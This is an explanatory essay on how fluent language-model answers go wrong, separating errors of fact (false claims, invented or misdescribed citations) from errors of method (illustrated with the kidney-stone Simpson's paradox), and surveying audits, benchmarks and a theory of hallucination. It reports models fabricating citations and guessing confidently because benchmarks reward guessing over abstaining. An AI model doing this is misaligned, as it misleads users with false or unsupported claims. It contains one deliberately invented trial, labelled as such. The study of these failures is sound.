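# Errors of Method and Errors of Fact in Fluent Language Model Outputs, and How Each Can Be Detected

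## Two ways a well-written answer can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to summarise medical studies, analyse data, draft legal arguments and work through mathematics. The answers usually read well, but some are wrong, in one of two different ways.

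An answer contains an *error of fact* when one of its claims is false, or when it cites a source that does not exist or does not contain the cited claim. It contains an *error of method* when its reasoning or procedure does not support its conclusion, even if every stated fact is true. An answer can contain both errors. A medical study from the 1980s illustrates the difference, because an answer can make either error using the same few numbers from it.

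### The kidney-stone data

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. In open surgery (treatment A in most retellings), the surgeon cuts through to the kidney. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B, or "keyhole surgery" below), the surgeon works through a small incision with a telescopic instrument. Each of these two treatments was given to 350 patients, and counted as a success if the patient's stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and keyhole surgery in 289 (83%).

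Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of the two works better, and gets this:

> In a 1986 study, open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), while keyhole surgery succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Keyhole surgery is therefore the more effective treatment for kidney stones.

Every number in this pooled answer (it pools all the patients together) is correct. A careful reader who looks up the abstract will find all four figures there, and will probably come away trusting the answer more. But the conclusion does not follow. To see why, we need the patients divided by the size of their stones, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) divides them:

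| Stone size | Open surgery (A) | Keyhole surgery (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones, but worse in the bottom row, which combines the two sizes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) recounts that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900.

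The arithmetic behind it is simple. An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two size groups, and the weights are the shares of patients in each group:

- Open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%
- Keyhole surgery: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

Small stones are easier to treat with either operation. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, and about three quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones, so the bottom row compares a mostly hard caseload with a mostly easy one. If both treatments had the same caseload, the 357 small and 343 large stones of the two groups combined, and kept the success rates for each stone size in the table, open surgery would succeed in 83% of cases and keyhole surgery in 78%. This reverses the pooled figures without correcting any number in the table. The pooled answer is wrong only because it compares groups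 with different mixes of stone sizes.

Here is another answer to the same question:

> Open surgery succeeded more often than keyhole surgery for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), so on these data it is more effective. Hartwell and Osei confirmed this in a randomised trial of 1,200 patients, published in the *European Archives of Stone Surgery* in 1991.

This time the comparison is the right one, but the trial is fictional, and its authors, journal and patients were invented for this example. A reader can discover this by searching for the article, without any knowledge of surgery or statistics. The error is also easy to fix, because deleting the second sentence leaves a reasonable answer. The pooled answer can't be fixed this way, because its only faulty sentence is the conclusion, and without the conclusion it no longer answers the question.

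### Why stone size belongs in the comparison

Splitting the data is not always right. Stone size belongs in this comparison because it was settled before anyone operated and was linked to both the treatment a patient got and how well it went. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calculates both links from the counts. Only 24% of patients with small stones had open surgery, compared with 77% of those with large stones. Treatment also succeeded more often for small stones, by 20 percentage points with open surgery and 18 with keyhole surgery.

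*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) attributes the imbalance to the doctors, who knew the size of the stones and gave the less invasive treatment to the easier cases. That seems plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the totals would mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of stone size whatever caused the imbalance. A variable that does this is usually called a *confounder*.

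The same counts could come from a different study, in which doctors randomly assign 700 patients to one of two drugs, 350 to each, and measure everyone's blood pressure a week later. The table's rows are now "low pressure" and "high pressure" instead of "small" and "large". On drug B, 270 of the 350 patients have low pressure after the week, compared with only 87 of the 350 on drug A. Patients with low pressure recover more often, and both drugs work mainly by lowering it. Here the bottom row is the right comparison, and drug B is better. Splitting the patients by blood pressure would hide most of drug B's benefit, which comes from getting more patients into the low-pressure row.

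So identical counts can support opposite conclusions. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) also uses the kidney stone example to show that the choice of treatment depends on the causal relations between treatment, recovery and stone size. The table doesn't contain this information, so readers need to know something about how patients ended up in each group and the order in which things happened. Readers of the pooled answer are even less able to judge it, because it omits stone size with no sign that anything is missing.

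The original abstract leaves it out too, as it has only the totals. Eight years passed before Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, discussed the study in the same journal as an example of confounding. When Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, responded, his letter ran under the heading "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians". (Multiple regression is a standard statistical technique for allowing for several variables at once.)

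The corrected comparison is less solid than its fame suggests, and judging how far to trust it also takes knowledge of the subject. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, rebuilt the table by type of operation. They left out one type of open surgery, ureterolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes a stone from the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. In their counts, open surgery succeeded in 38 of 44 small-stone cases. The usual figure of 81 of 87 must therefore include 43 more operations, all successful, which are apparently the ureterolithotomies. Without them, the small-stone success rates are almost the same, at 86.4% for open surgery and 86.7% for keyhole surgery. Open surgery keeps its lead on large stones, but with equal caseloads its overall lead shrinks from about five points to about two. A urologist would have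 to judge whether operations on the ureter belong in this comparison, because the percentages alone can't settle it.

There may be other confounders that nobody recorded. The online essay *Confounding* suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its result, and adds that there is no way to know whether adjusting for it would reverse the conclusion again. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* examines the general worry that the conclusion might keep reversing as researchers observe more factors. The kidney-stone patients were not in a randomised trial, which is the standard protection because random assignment prevents any trait of the patient or surgeon, recorded or not, from influencing the choice of treatment.

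These points don't make the pooled answer right, but they do mean that "open surgery is more effective" holds only under certain conditions. Whether patients should choose open surgery also depends on its risks and cost. It carries a greater risk of complications, and Charig and colleagues put its total cost at £3,500 a patient, against £1,861 for keyhole surgery.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *A First Course in Causal Inference* includes data on people who did and did not go through a job training programme. In a simple comparison, the trainees earned about $8,500 less a year. Once the analysis adjusts for the background characteristics in the data, the programme appears to raise earnings by about $1,070, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. An answer based on the simple comparison could quote its figure correctly and still recommend that a government close a useful programme.

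### Terms

In logic, a *premise* is a claim that an argument starts from, the *conclusion* is the claim it is meant to establish, and an *inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true.

The pooled answer has true premises but an invalid inference. It would be valid if we added the premise that the two groups of patients were alike in everything else that affects success. That premise is false, so the argument would still be unsound, but a reader could see the weak point and question it. The answer as written leaves the premise unstated, which is typical of errors of method.

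Strict validity is too high a standard for most empirical work, since even a large randomised trial only makes its conclusion probable. An empirical argument contains an error of method if its premises support the conclusion less than the answer claims, by the standards of the field whose methods the answer uses. This test is vaguer than the logician's definition, and people who know the field will sometimes disagree about particular cases.

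Some further terms concern readers and what they can do:

- *Fluency* is how easily a text reads. Correct grammar, clear order and a confident, professional tone all add to it.
- A *non-expert* is a reader without training in the field whose methods the answer uses, whatever their other education. The relevant field for the pooled answer is the statistics of comparing groups. A surgeon who has removed hundreds of kidney stones but never studied that subject is a non-expert here, although the surgeon's experience might well prompt the right question about stone size.
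- A *lookup check* tests one claim by comparing it with a source, without judging the argument around it. Finding the figure 289 in the abstract is a lookup check, and so is searching for Hartwell and Osei's trial.

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learned the probabilities from an enormous body of writing, and later training adjusted them towards answers that people or automatic tests rated highly. Clear, confident prose is therefore its normal output, whether or not the reasoning holds up, so readers can't use fluency to tell right answers from wrong ones.

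The invented trial seems easy to detect, because almost anyone can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. The pooled answer passes every lookup check a reader could run, so someone has to notice that the comparison is unfair. It is an open question how many readers would notice, and what test a hospital or software company should use instead when it needs to check thousands of such answers.

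## Errors of fact: false claims, invented sources and misdescribed sources

Errors of fact come in three kinds: *false claims*, such as "open surgery succeeded in 293 of 350 patients"; *invented sources*, such as Hartwell and Osei's trial; and *misdescribed sources*, which are real works that don't contain the claims the answer cites them for. Researchers often call these errors *hallucinations* when a language model makes them, but disagree on exactly what the word covers.

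### What exposes each kind

A reader can detect a false claim by comparing it with a reliable source. The abstract of the 1986 study is enough to correct 293 to 273. But in a technical subject, the reader may have no reason to suspect an error. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. A biology textbook refutes this, since respiration breaks glucose down, but a reader who has forgotten that won't think to check.

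A reader can detect an invented source by searching for its title and author. Clicking on the link isn't enough. When the study *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health, 35 of the 176 citations were invented. GPT-4o gave DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles) for 33 of these, and 21 of the 33 led to a real article about something else. A failed search doesn't quite prove that a source was invented, because databases have gaps and authors make mistakes in the titles of real works.

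A misdescribed source takes more work to detect, because the reader has to find the source, read it and understand it. Suppose an answer includes this sentence: "In a randomised trial, Charig and colleagues (1986) found that keyhole surgery succeeded more often than open surgery." The article exists, and its abstract reports a higher success rate for keyhole surgery, but the study wasn't randomised. To notice this, a reader must check how patients were assigned to each operation and know how random assignment is usually reported. This takes only a little expertise, but of the same kind that would help someone see the unfair comparison in the pooled answer. Checking a citation to a theorem or a court judgment can require much more expertise. Mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs have found misdescribed sources too.

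So some errors of fact are out of reach for a non-expert, even though in principle a lookup check would settle them.

### How many invented sources get through

ChatGPT invented 51% of its citations in 2023, according to *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which combines six early studies covering 732 citations. Later rates vary widely by model and topic. In the mental health study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, about which there is less to cite. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions a rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

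Whether the user asks for citations also matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't request them. It also found that a simple filter, keeping only citations on which at least three models agreed, raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%.

These experiments measure what models produce before anyone checks it. To find out how much of it ends up in the scientific literature, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

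Some references still had no match, but this was already so before ChatGPT existed, because of formatting faults and works that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. They took the unmatched rate from before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Archive | Contents | Estimated share of references that are invented |
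|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives took in 146,932 invented citations in 2025. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. The excess is larger in fields and papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the estimate. The estimate probably undercounts false references overall, because Zhao and colleagues checked only whether the cited title existed.

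Most of the affected papers contain just a few invented references among many real ones, so the invented ones are hard to notice. Moderators, editors and referees miss most of them. An estimated 78.8% of the invented citations in arXiv submissions passed the site's moderators. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented citations were still there after editing and peer review. Referees are experts and could check a reference with a one-minute search, so it seems that few of them do.

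People who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, papers with invented citations had last authors who had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last authors on comparable papers. They may know the literature less well and so fail to notice a strange title, or they may use language models more. The audit can't separate these explanations.

AI conferences have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found invented citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It also cites a count of more than 50 invented citations in submissions to another large conference, ICLR 2026, some of them in papers that reviewers had scored 8 out of 10. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three language processing conference series in 2024 and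 2025, and confirmed each suspicious case by hand. Its full title gives a figure of 300 papers, which would be 1.7% of those searched.

Invented citations have also turned up in court filings and government reports. Zhao and colleagues chose science because its databases make it easy to check whether a paper exists. This also made their large audit possible, since a computer can match the titles of papers without analyzing their contents. Title matching can't detect a misdescribed source, because the source exists and its title matches, so these counts exclude misdescribed sources.

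### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace false claims to both main stages of training. They show that the first stage, *pretraining* on a huge collection of documents, leads to false statements even if every document is correct.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model passes a statement as valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then:

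- error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it passes and the total probability of those statements in the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero. The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates each false statement it passes with a probability above 1/E.

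For any person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is tiny. If the birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, because no pattern reveals it. The model has learned that a date follows "was born on", so it still produces a date.

Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these is that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times. To derive the rule, they build on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of items occurring once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

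Invented sources fit this explanation less well. Authors and publishers mention an article in many places, so few articles should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network may be a poorer way to store titles than a database. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation from the rule about one-off facts.

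The theory's limit also applies only to pretrained models. A system that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say models still guess after the second stage of training because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".

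Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. If the test instead deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

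Suppose a model takes a 100-question test, knows 60 of the answers, and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. With no penalty for wrong answers, its expected score is 70 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) Guessing then adds 10 points for correct answers and subtracts 90 for the 30 wrong ones, which lowers the expected score to −20. If the model abstains, it still scores 60.

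Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. To see what this does to a developer's choices, they ran an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each question once as usual. Then they answered again with a consistency check, in which the model wrote two independent answers and abstained if they disagreed. The right answers below are the reported accuracies, and the wrong ones follow by subtraction from the reported scores, so they may be off by a point:

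| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models, by two thirds in Gemini's case. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The ranking also depends on the score. GPT-5 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy, but Claude is slightly ahead if each wrong answer loses one point, because it abstained on about a third of the questions.

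Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the questions in existing tests but stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. When they did this, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

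This is good evidence that common tests favour models that guess. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers training towards those tests. Users also don't normally state a penalty when they ask a question, as the *Nature* version concedes.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future reports second-hand that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that scores the two separately. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. The two GPT-5.5 figures add up to more than 100%, so they must be shares of different totals. If the hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of the whole test.

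### Fact-checking from memory

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested whether a language model could find the false claims in a text just by reading it. They worked at Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper publisher, and studied 234 printed corrections to see what kinds of mistakes journalists make. They then planted similar errors in other Nikkei articles, replacing names, dates, numbers and units, and asked models to mark the wrong words.

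GPT-5.4 did best. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were errors (its *precision*), but it marked only 38.8% of all the wrong words (its *recall*). Its F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, was 52.0%.

It was best at detecting errors that were evident from the surrounding text and worse at detecting those that required knowledge of the world. Wrong units and misplaced zeros were relatively easy to detect because they tend to produce absurd claims, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams.

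On 147 real errors from the printed corrections, the F1 score fell to 16.9%. These errors had already got past Nikkei's own editors, so they were probably harder than average. Iwamoto and colleagues gave the model no search engine or archive. Human journalists wrote the articles, and some of their mistakes, such as confusing two Japanese characters that sound the same, hardly ever occur in the collections of language model errors that Iwamoto and colleagues examined. The result is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-5.4 would check another model's answer if it had sources to consult. It does suggest that asking a model to read through a text and report anything false is a weak safeguard.

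Older and smaller models have similar trouble. Wang and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 1,001 answers from a science forum, such as "RNA" in place of "DNA", and human annotators kept only the plausible errors. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a single answer contained an error 67% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. Given the original and altered answers side by side, it did slightly worse, at 60%. Across the models in the study, most of the wrong guesses about where the error was pointed to words unrelated to it.

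In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect 11 types of hallucination. It was 89% accurate at identifying whether a text contained a hallucination, but its F1 score on facts that the writer had recalled wrongly was only 36%. It often classified these errors as correct, mainly because it lacked the relevant factual knowledge.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

If a model doesn't know the facts, the obvious remedy is to let it look them up. Automatic factuality evaluations do this in four steps:

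1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. A search program retrieves evidence for each claim, from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from the web.
3. A language model compares each claim with its evidence and labels it as supported or not.
4. The evaluation reports the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Min and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 as FActScore and used it to check biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, uses Google searches instead, so it can handle a wider range of topics. The newer benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list include HALoGEN, with 10,923 samples, and HalluLens, with 5,000, both from 2025. Tests such as SimpleQA don't need the splitting step because the answer to each question is a single claim.

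The procedure works well on the kind of text for which Min and colleagues designed it. A biography is mostly a list of separate facts, and if each one is right, the biography is right. An argument is different, as we can see by running the pooled answer about kidney stones through the four steps by hand, with the abstract of the 1986 study as the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence in the abstract | Verdict |
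|---|---|---|
| A 1986 study reported results for open and keyhole surgery | It is that study | Supported |
| Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) | Same figures | Supported |
| Keyhole surgery succeeded in 289 of 350 patients (83%) | Same figures | Supported |
| Keyhole surgery is the more effective treatment | It had the higher success rate | Supported |

The answer scores 4 out of 4, or 100%. Its mistake is in the step from the two success rates to the conclusion, marked by the word "therefore". Splitting the answer into separate claims removes that word, and no later step checks whether the second and third claims adequately support the fourth. The formula in step 4 can't detect the mistake, since it only adds up verdicts on single claims. The answer also loses no points for leaving out stone size, because an omission isn't a claim.

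The other answer from the previous section made the right comparison and then cited an invented trial. It splits into two claims about success rates, one conclusion, and three claims about the trial: that it confirmed the result, had 1,200 patients, and appeared in a certain journal in 1991. The stone-size table supports the first three but not the last three, so the answer scores 50%. A hospital that used this score to choose between the two answers would pick the one with the wrong conclusion.

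If a better search in step 2 retrieved an article about the kidney-stone data and Simpson's paradox, the model in step 3 could reject the pooled answer's conclusion, and the score would drop to 75%. But this works only because the example is famous enough for someone to have published the correction, and no such article exists when a chatbot analyses a hospital's unpublished data.

The earliest form of the theory of hallucination has a similar limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on text like Wikipedia's hallucinates only when it produces a statement that such text would not contain, so a fallacy common in the documents would count as a fact.

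## Errors of method: kinds, and cases that are hard to classify

The pooled answer's mistake is in how its claims fit together. To describe mistakes of this sort, we can write an answer as a list of premises P1, P2, ..., Pn, a conclusion C, and an inference from the premises to C. For the pooled answer:

- P1: Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%).
- P2: Keyhole surgery succeeded in 289 of 350 patients (83%).
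- C: Keyhole surgery is the more effective treatment for kidney stones.

In these terms, an error of method means that P1 to Pn don't support C to the degree claimed. Weakening the conclusion can remove the error. For example, P1 and P2 do support "keyhole surgery had the higher overall success rate in this study, though its patients may have been easier to treat".

### Eight kinds of error

These kinds overlap, and one answer can contain several of them.

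In an *invalid step*, the conclusion simply doesn't follow. Suppose a company asks a chatbot about last night's server crashes:

> Every server that crashed last night was running version 4.2. Any server that runs version 4.2 will therefore crash.

If ten servers crashed and 500 run version 4.2, the first sentence can be true and the second badly wrong.

An *omission* is a premise, condition or step that the argument needs and the text leaves out:

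> To solve x² = 5x, divide both sides by x. This gives x = 5, so 5 is the only solution.

Dividing by x is allowed only if x isn't zero. The answer leaves out this condition and so misses the other solution, x = 0.

Most omissions are harmless. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, the philosopher David Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio talk shows. According to Aristotle, speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows the prize there is a crown. An omission becomes an error of method when the missing premise is false, or doubtful enough that it should have been stated.

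Leaving out details can also be an error of method. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists asked questions about their own papers and assessed the answers of a system built on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. One question was how a team had tested its microphones before using them. The system correctly listed four measurements but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test environment. The experts considered this misleading because the measurements mean different things under different conditions. A summary that leaves out an interesting detail contains no error of method if its conclusion still stands.

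Answers can also use a *theorem or statistical test where its conditions fail*:

> Ten patients took the drug and ten took a placebo, and a nurse measured each patient's blood pressure 20 times. A t-test on the 400 readings gives p = 0.003, so the drug lowers blood pressure.

A t-test compares two averages. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug does nothing. The standard calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but 20 readings from the same person tend to be similar. If there are N readings in total, m per patient, and the correlation between two readings from the same patient is ρ, they carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent readings. For 400 readings, 20 per patient, with ρ = 0.8, that is 400/16.2, or about 25, so the correct p-value could be far above 0.003. Theorems also have conditions.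 The function 1/x equals −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1 but is never zero in between. The intermediate value theorem doesn't guarantee a zero here because it requires the function to be continuous on the whole interval, and 1/x is undefined at x = 0.

An *unfair comparison* has a relevant difference between the two sides besides the one under study:

> Program A solved 62% of the coding problems, with five attempts at each. Program B solved only 55%, with one attempt at each, so A is better at coding.

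If all problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, a program that succeeded in 17.6% of its attempts would solve 62% of the problems within five attempts, since 1 − 0.824⁵ = 0.62. A reader of this answer can at least see that the numbers of attempts differed. Because the pooled answer doesn't mention stone size, it is both an unfair comparison and an omission.

*Circular reasoning* assumes what it sets out to show. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, gave language models short sentences and asked who a pronoun referred to. One sentence was "The analyst walked to the cashier because she needed to make a deposit." A model answered like this:

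> It was the analyst who had a deposit to make. "She" is therefore the analyst.

(This is a paraphrase.) The model's premise is true only if "she" is the analyst, so it can't help anyone who is unsure who "she" is. Circular reasoning doesn't quite fit the definition of an error of method, because a claim does follow from itself. The definition covers circular reasoning only if "support" means giving someone who doesn't already believe C a reason to believe it.

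In an *analysis chosen after seeing the results*, the fault is in how the analyst arrived at the calculation:

> The drug had no effect in the trial as a whole. However, it reduced symptoms in women over 60 (p = 0.03), so doctors should prescribe it to this group.

If a drug does nothing, about one test in 20 will still give a p-value below 0.05. An analyst who tests such a drug in 20 independent subgroups has a 64% chance of finding at least one such result (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same p-value for women over 60 would be much better evidence if the analyst had picked that subgroup in advance. The answer omits how many subgroups the analyst tried, so a reader can't judge how strong the evidence is.

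A *sound answer to a different question* supports some conclusion well, but not the one the user asked about. Suppose a patient asks whether a drug would help her live longer:

> Yes, the drug is effective. In a large randomised trial, tumours shrank in 40% of patients who took it, compared with 10% of those on a placebo.

The trial shows that the drug shrinks tumours, but patients whose tumours shrink don't always live longer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues use the term *question redirection* for answering a different question from the one asked. One of their scientists asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that steer light by diffraction, and was told about their properties and uses instead. The scientist said that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

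Finally, an answer can reach a *correct conclusion by an unsound route*:

> To simplify 16/64, cancel the 6 above and below the line. This leaves 1/4.

The result is right, but the same procedure turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Liu and colleagues found many cases of this kind. One model correctly decided that "his" referred to an attendant who kept raising his voice, but the only reason it gave was that "his" refers to a male person, and the other person in the sentence could also have been male. Anyone who grades only the final answer will give responses like this full marks.

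### Turning a bad inference into a false premise

There is a general argument that errors of method are really errors of fact. Any invalid argument with premises P1 to Pn and conclusion C becomes valid if we add the premise "if P1 to Pn, then C", which logicians call the argument's *associated conditional*. For the pooled answer, it is "if open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and keyhole surgery in 83%, then keyhole surgery is more effective". The conclusion now follows by *modus ponens*, the rule that allows us to infer C from "P" and "if P, then C", and the mistake has become a false premise. If this always works, every error of method is an error of fact in an unstated premise.

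Some logicians do analyse arguments this way, an approach Xie (2020) calls *reconstructive deductivism*. They interpret every informal argument as an attempt at a valid one and add the premises needed to make it valid, so assessing the argument means assessing its premises.

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1987), in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, objects that every argument would then be equally good as a piece of reasoning. Fallacies would disappear, along with ordinary generalisations from experience and arguments by analogy, because each would turn into a valid argument with a debatable premise. She also points out that there are indefinitely many ways to complete an argument. At least three premises would complete the pooled answer:

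- If open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and keyhole surgery in 83%, then keyhole surgery is more effective.
- Whichever of two treatments has the higher success rate is the more effective.
- The two groups of patients were alike in everything else that affects success.

The associated conditional only repeats the argument. The general rule is easy to refute, but someone could reject it and still think this particular comparison was fair. The premise about similar patients is the most useful, because a reader who has it knows what to investigate. But nothing in the pooled answer identifies it as the missing premise, and a critic who supplies it has already worked out what is wrong.

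Lewis Carroll found a deeper problem with adding premises. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise asks Achilles to consider a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise imagines two readers who don't yet have to accept Z. One agrees that Z follows from A and B but doubts that A and B are true, and so suspects an error of fact. The other accepts A and B but doubts that Z follows, and so suspects an error of method.

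The Tortoise then plays the reader who doubts the step. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because he might doubt that Z follows from A, B and C. Achilles adds (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that as well, and asks for the next one. Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

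Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but philosophers of logic now consider it a classic. Govier draws the usual lesson from it: at some point people must use a rule of inference without stating it as a premise, or they could never infer anything. Plumer (2000), in *The paradoxical associated conditional of enthymemes*, adds that the associated conditional represents the whole argument, so treating it as one of the argument's own premises starts Carroll's regress. (An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated premise.)

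I don't think the regress fully answers the objection, since a critic who adds a single conditional to the pooled answer can stop there.

The only inference left is modus ponens, which almost nobody doubts. Carroll's dialogue proves that some rule of inference must remain outside the premises, but not that this bad inference must.

A better reply is that rewriting the error as a false premise doesn't help anyone find it. A reader can't look up whether success rates of 78% and 83% mean that keyhole surgery is more effective. They still have to ask whether the comparison is fair, which is a judgement of method. Govier says that the associated conditional is no easier or harder to assess than the original argument, and Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, describes it as little more than an assurance that the gap can be filled.

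Hitchcock proposes a more useful rewriting. He replaces the particular things in the associated conditional with variables, rather than filling the gap, and asks whether the resulting general rule is acceptable. The Doreius argument becomes "everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", which is true. The pooled answer becomes "if treatment X succeeds in a larger share of its patients than treatment Y, X is more effective". A reader who has never heard of Simpson's paradox might still think of a counterexample, such as a hospital that has a lower survival rate because it takes the sickest patients.

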